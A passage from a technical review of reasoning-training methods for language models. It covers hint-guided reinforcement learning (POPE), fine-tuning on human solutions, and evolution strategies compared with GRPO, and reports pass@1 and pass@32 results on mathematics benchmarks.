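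The model trained on the hard problems, so the first two columns measure how well it learned them, not how well it generalises. The gains on HMMT, a competition it didn't train on, are better evidence of a broader skill. Pass@1 rose too, though by only 0.1 points on AIME 2025 with 1,000 easy problems. Hints also reduced the slowdown that easy problems had caused.

Practice with a hint can carry over to attempts without one because a long solution has stages. Suppose the model reaches a useful halfway point unaided in 1% of attempts and finishes from there 2% of the time. Its success probability is 0.0002, and a group of eight attempts contains a success 0.16% of the time. If practice with hints raises the finishing rate to 50%, the success probability rises to 0.005, and a group of eight contains a success 3.9% of the time. Ordinary training without the hint then has successes to reinforce.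 This fails if the model never reaches the halfway point unaided.

Qu and colleagues argue that training with hints helps models solve problems without them because models often go back over earlier steps. A model that restates or rechecks the hint practises reasoning from nearer the beginning of the problem. To test this, they changed the prompt to forbid repeating or referring to any part of the hint. The model then solved more problems with hints but did worse at pass@32 without them, as their explanation predicts. However, the new prompt may also have made problems with and without hints look less alike to the model, which would reduce the carry-over for a different reason.

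The same human solutions were much less useful as text to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning on them left pass@16 on the hard problems at 12.4%. Fine-tuning on the hint followed by the model's own successful continuation gave 24.5%, still below the score from reinforcement learning without hints. Qu and colleagues think that human solutions are too unlike the model's own reasoning, and that imitating them disrupts it.

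POPE is the only method here that gives a direct positive signal on a problem the model can't yet solve. It needs a trustworthy solution to every hard problem, so it can't be used on open questions. It also needs extra sampling to find the right hint length, and a model that follows instructions well.

### Searching over weights

*Evolution strategies* replace the usual gradient estimate. Instead of adjusting the model according to which answers succeeded, the method makes random changes to its weights and checks which changed models score better. At each step it draws N random perturbations ε, runs each changed model on a set of problems, and standardises the N total rewards into scores s. It then updates the weights θ by

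θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ s_i ε_i

where α sets the step size. This needs no backpropagation, the memory-hungry computation behind ordinary gradients.

Two studies from August 2026 report that evolution strategies preserve coverage better than reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) matched the computation of the two methods, using 32 perturbations for evolution strategies and groups of 8 for GRPO. They trained the first three models below on GSM8K and the last on harder mathematics. Each cell gives average pass@1 and pass@32 in per cent.

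| Model | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

Evolution strategies had the highest pass@32 in every row, but GRPO always had the higher pass@1. For the 7-billion-parameter model, evolution strategies lowered pass@1 slightly and left pass@32 almost unchanged, so the model may have learned little. Splitting the training between the two methods gave mixed results. Evolution strategies followed by GRPO reached a pass@1 of 52.3 and a pass@32 of 79.2 on the last model, a good compromise, but only 46.7 and 76.5 on Llama, both lower than with GRPO alone.

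Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, tested models with up to 32 billion parameters and as many as 128 samples per problem. Reinforcement learning was usually ahead at one attempt and behind from about two attempts onward. They also counted the problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained and lost relative to its base model, using Oat-Zero, a public checkpoint, to represent reinforcement learning:

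| Benchmark | Gained, evolution strategies | Gained, reinforcement learning | Lost, evolution strategies | Lost, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| OlympiadBench | 56 | 33 | 15 | 49 |
| Minerva | 22 | 16 | 6 | 40 |

The 84 gains against 24 losses are strong evidence that coverage grew, and that evolution strategies don't preserve coverage only because the model learns nothing.

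Why they do so is less clear. Ba and colleagues prove that samples from a population of different models include a correct answer at least as often as the same number of samples from one model with the same average success rate. But training produces a single model, and their proof that it keeps this advantage assumes that the update preserves enough of the population's success. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the method favours weights that still perform well after small random changes, and that such weights support a wider range of solutions.

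The formula gives harder problems no extra weight, and neither explanation involves doing so. For small perturbations, the average update points in the same direction as plain policy gradient on the average success rate. Standardising the total rewards rescales every problem's contribution by the same factor. Rarely solved problems would therefore keep the same small share of the signal, and a problem that none of the perturbed models solves would contribute nothing.

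Gentler training may explain part of the difference. Evolution strategies usually raised pass@1 less than reinforcement learning did, and stopping a reinforcement learning run early also preserves more coverage. Comparing evolution strategies with reinforcement learning checkpoints at the same pass@1 would show how much of the advantage comes from the method itself.
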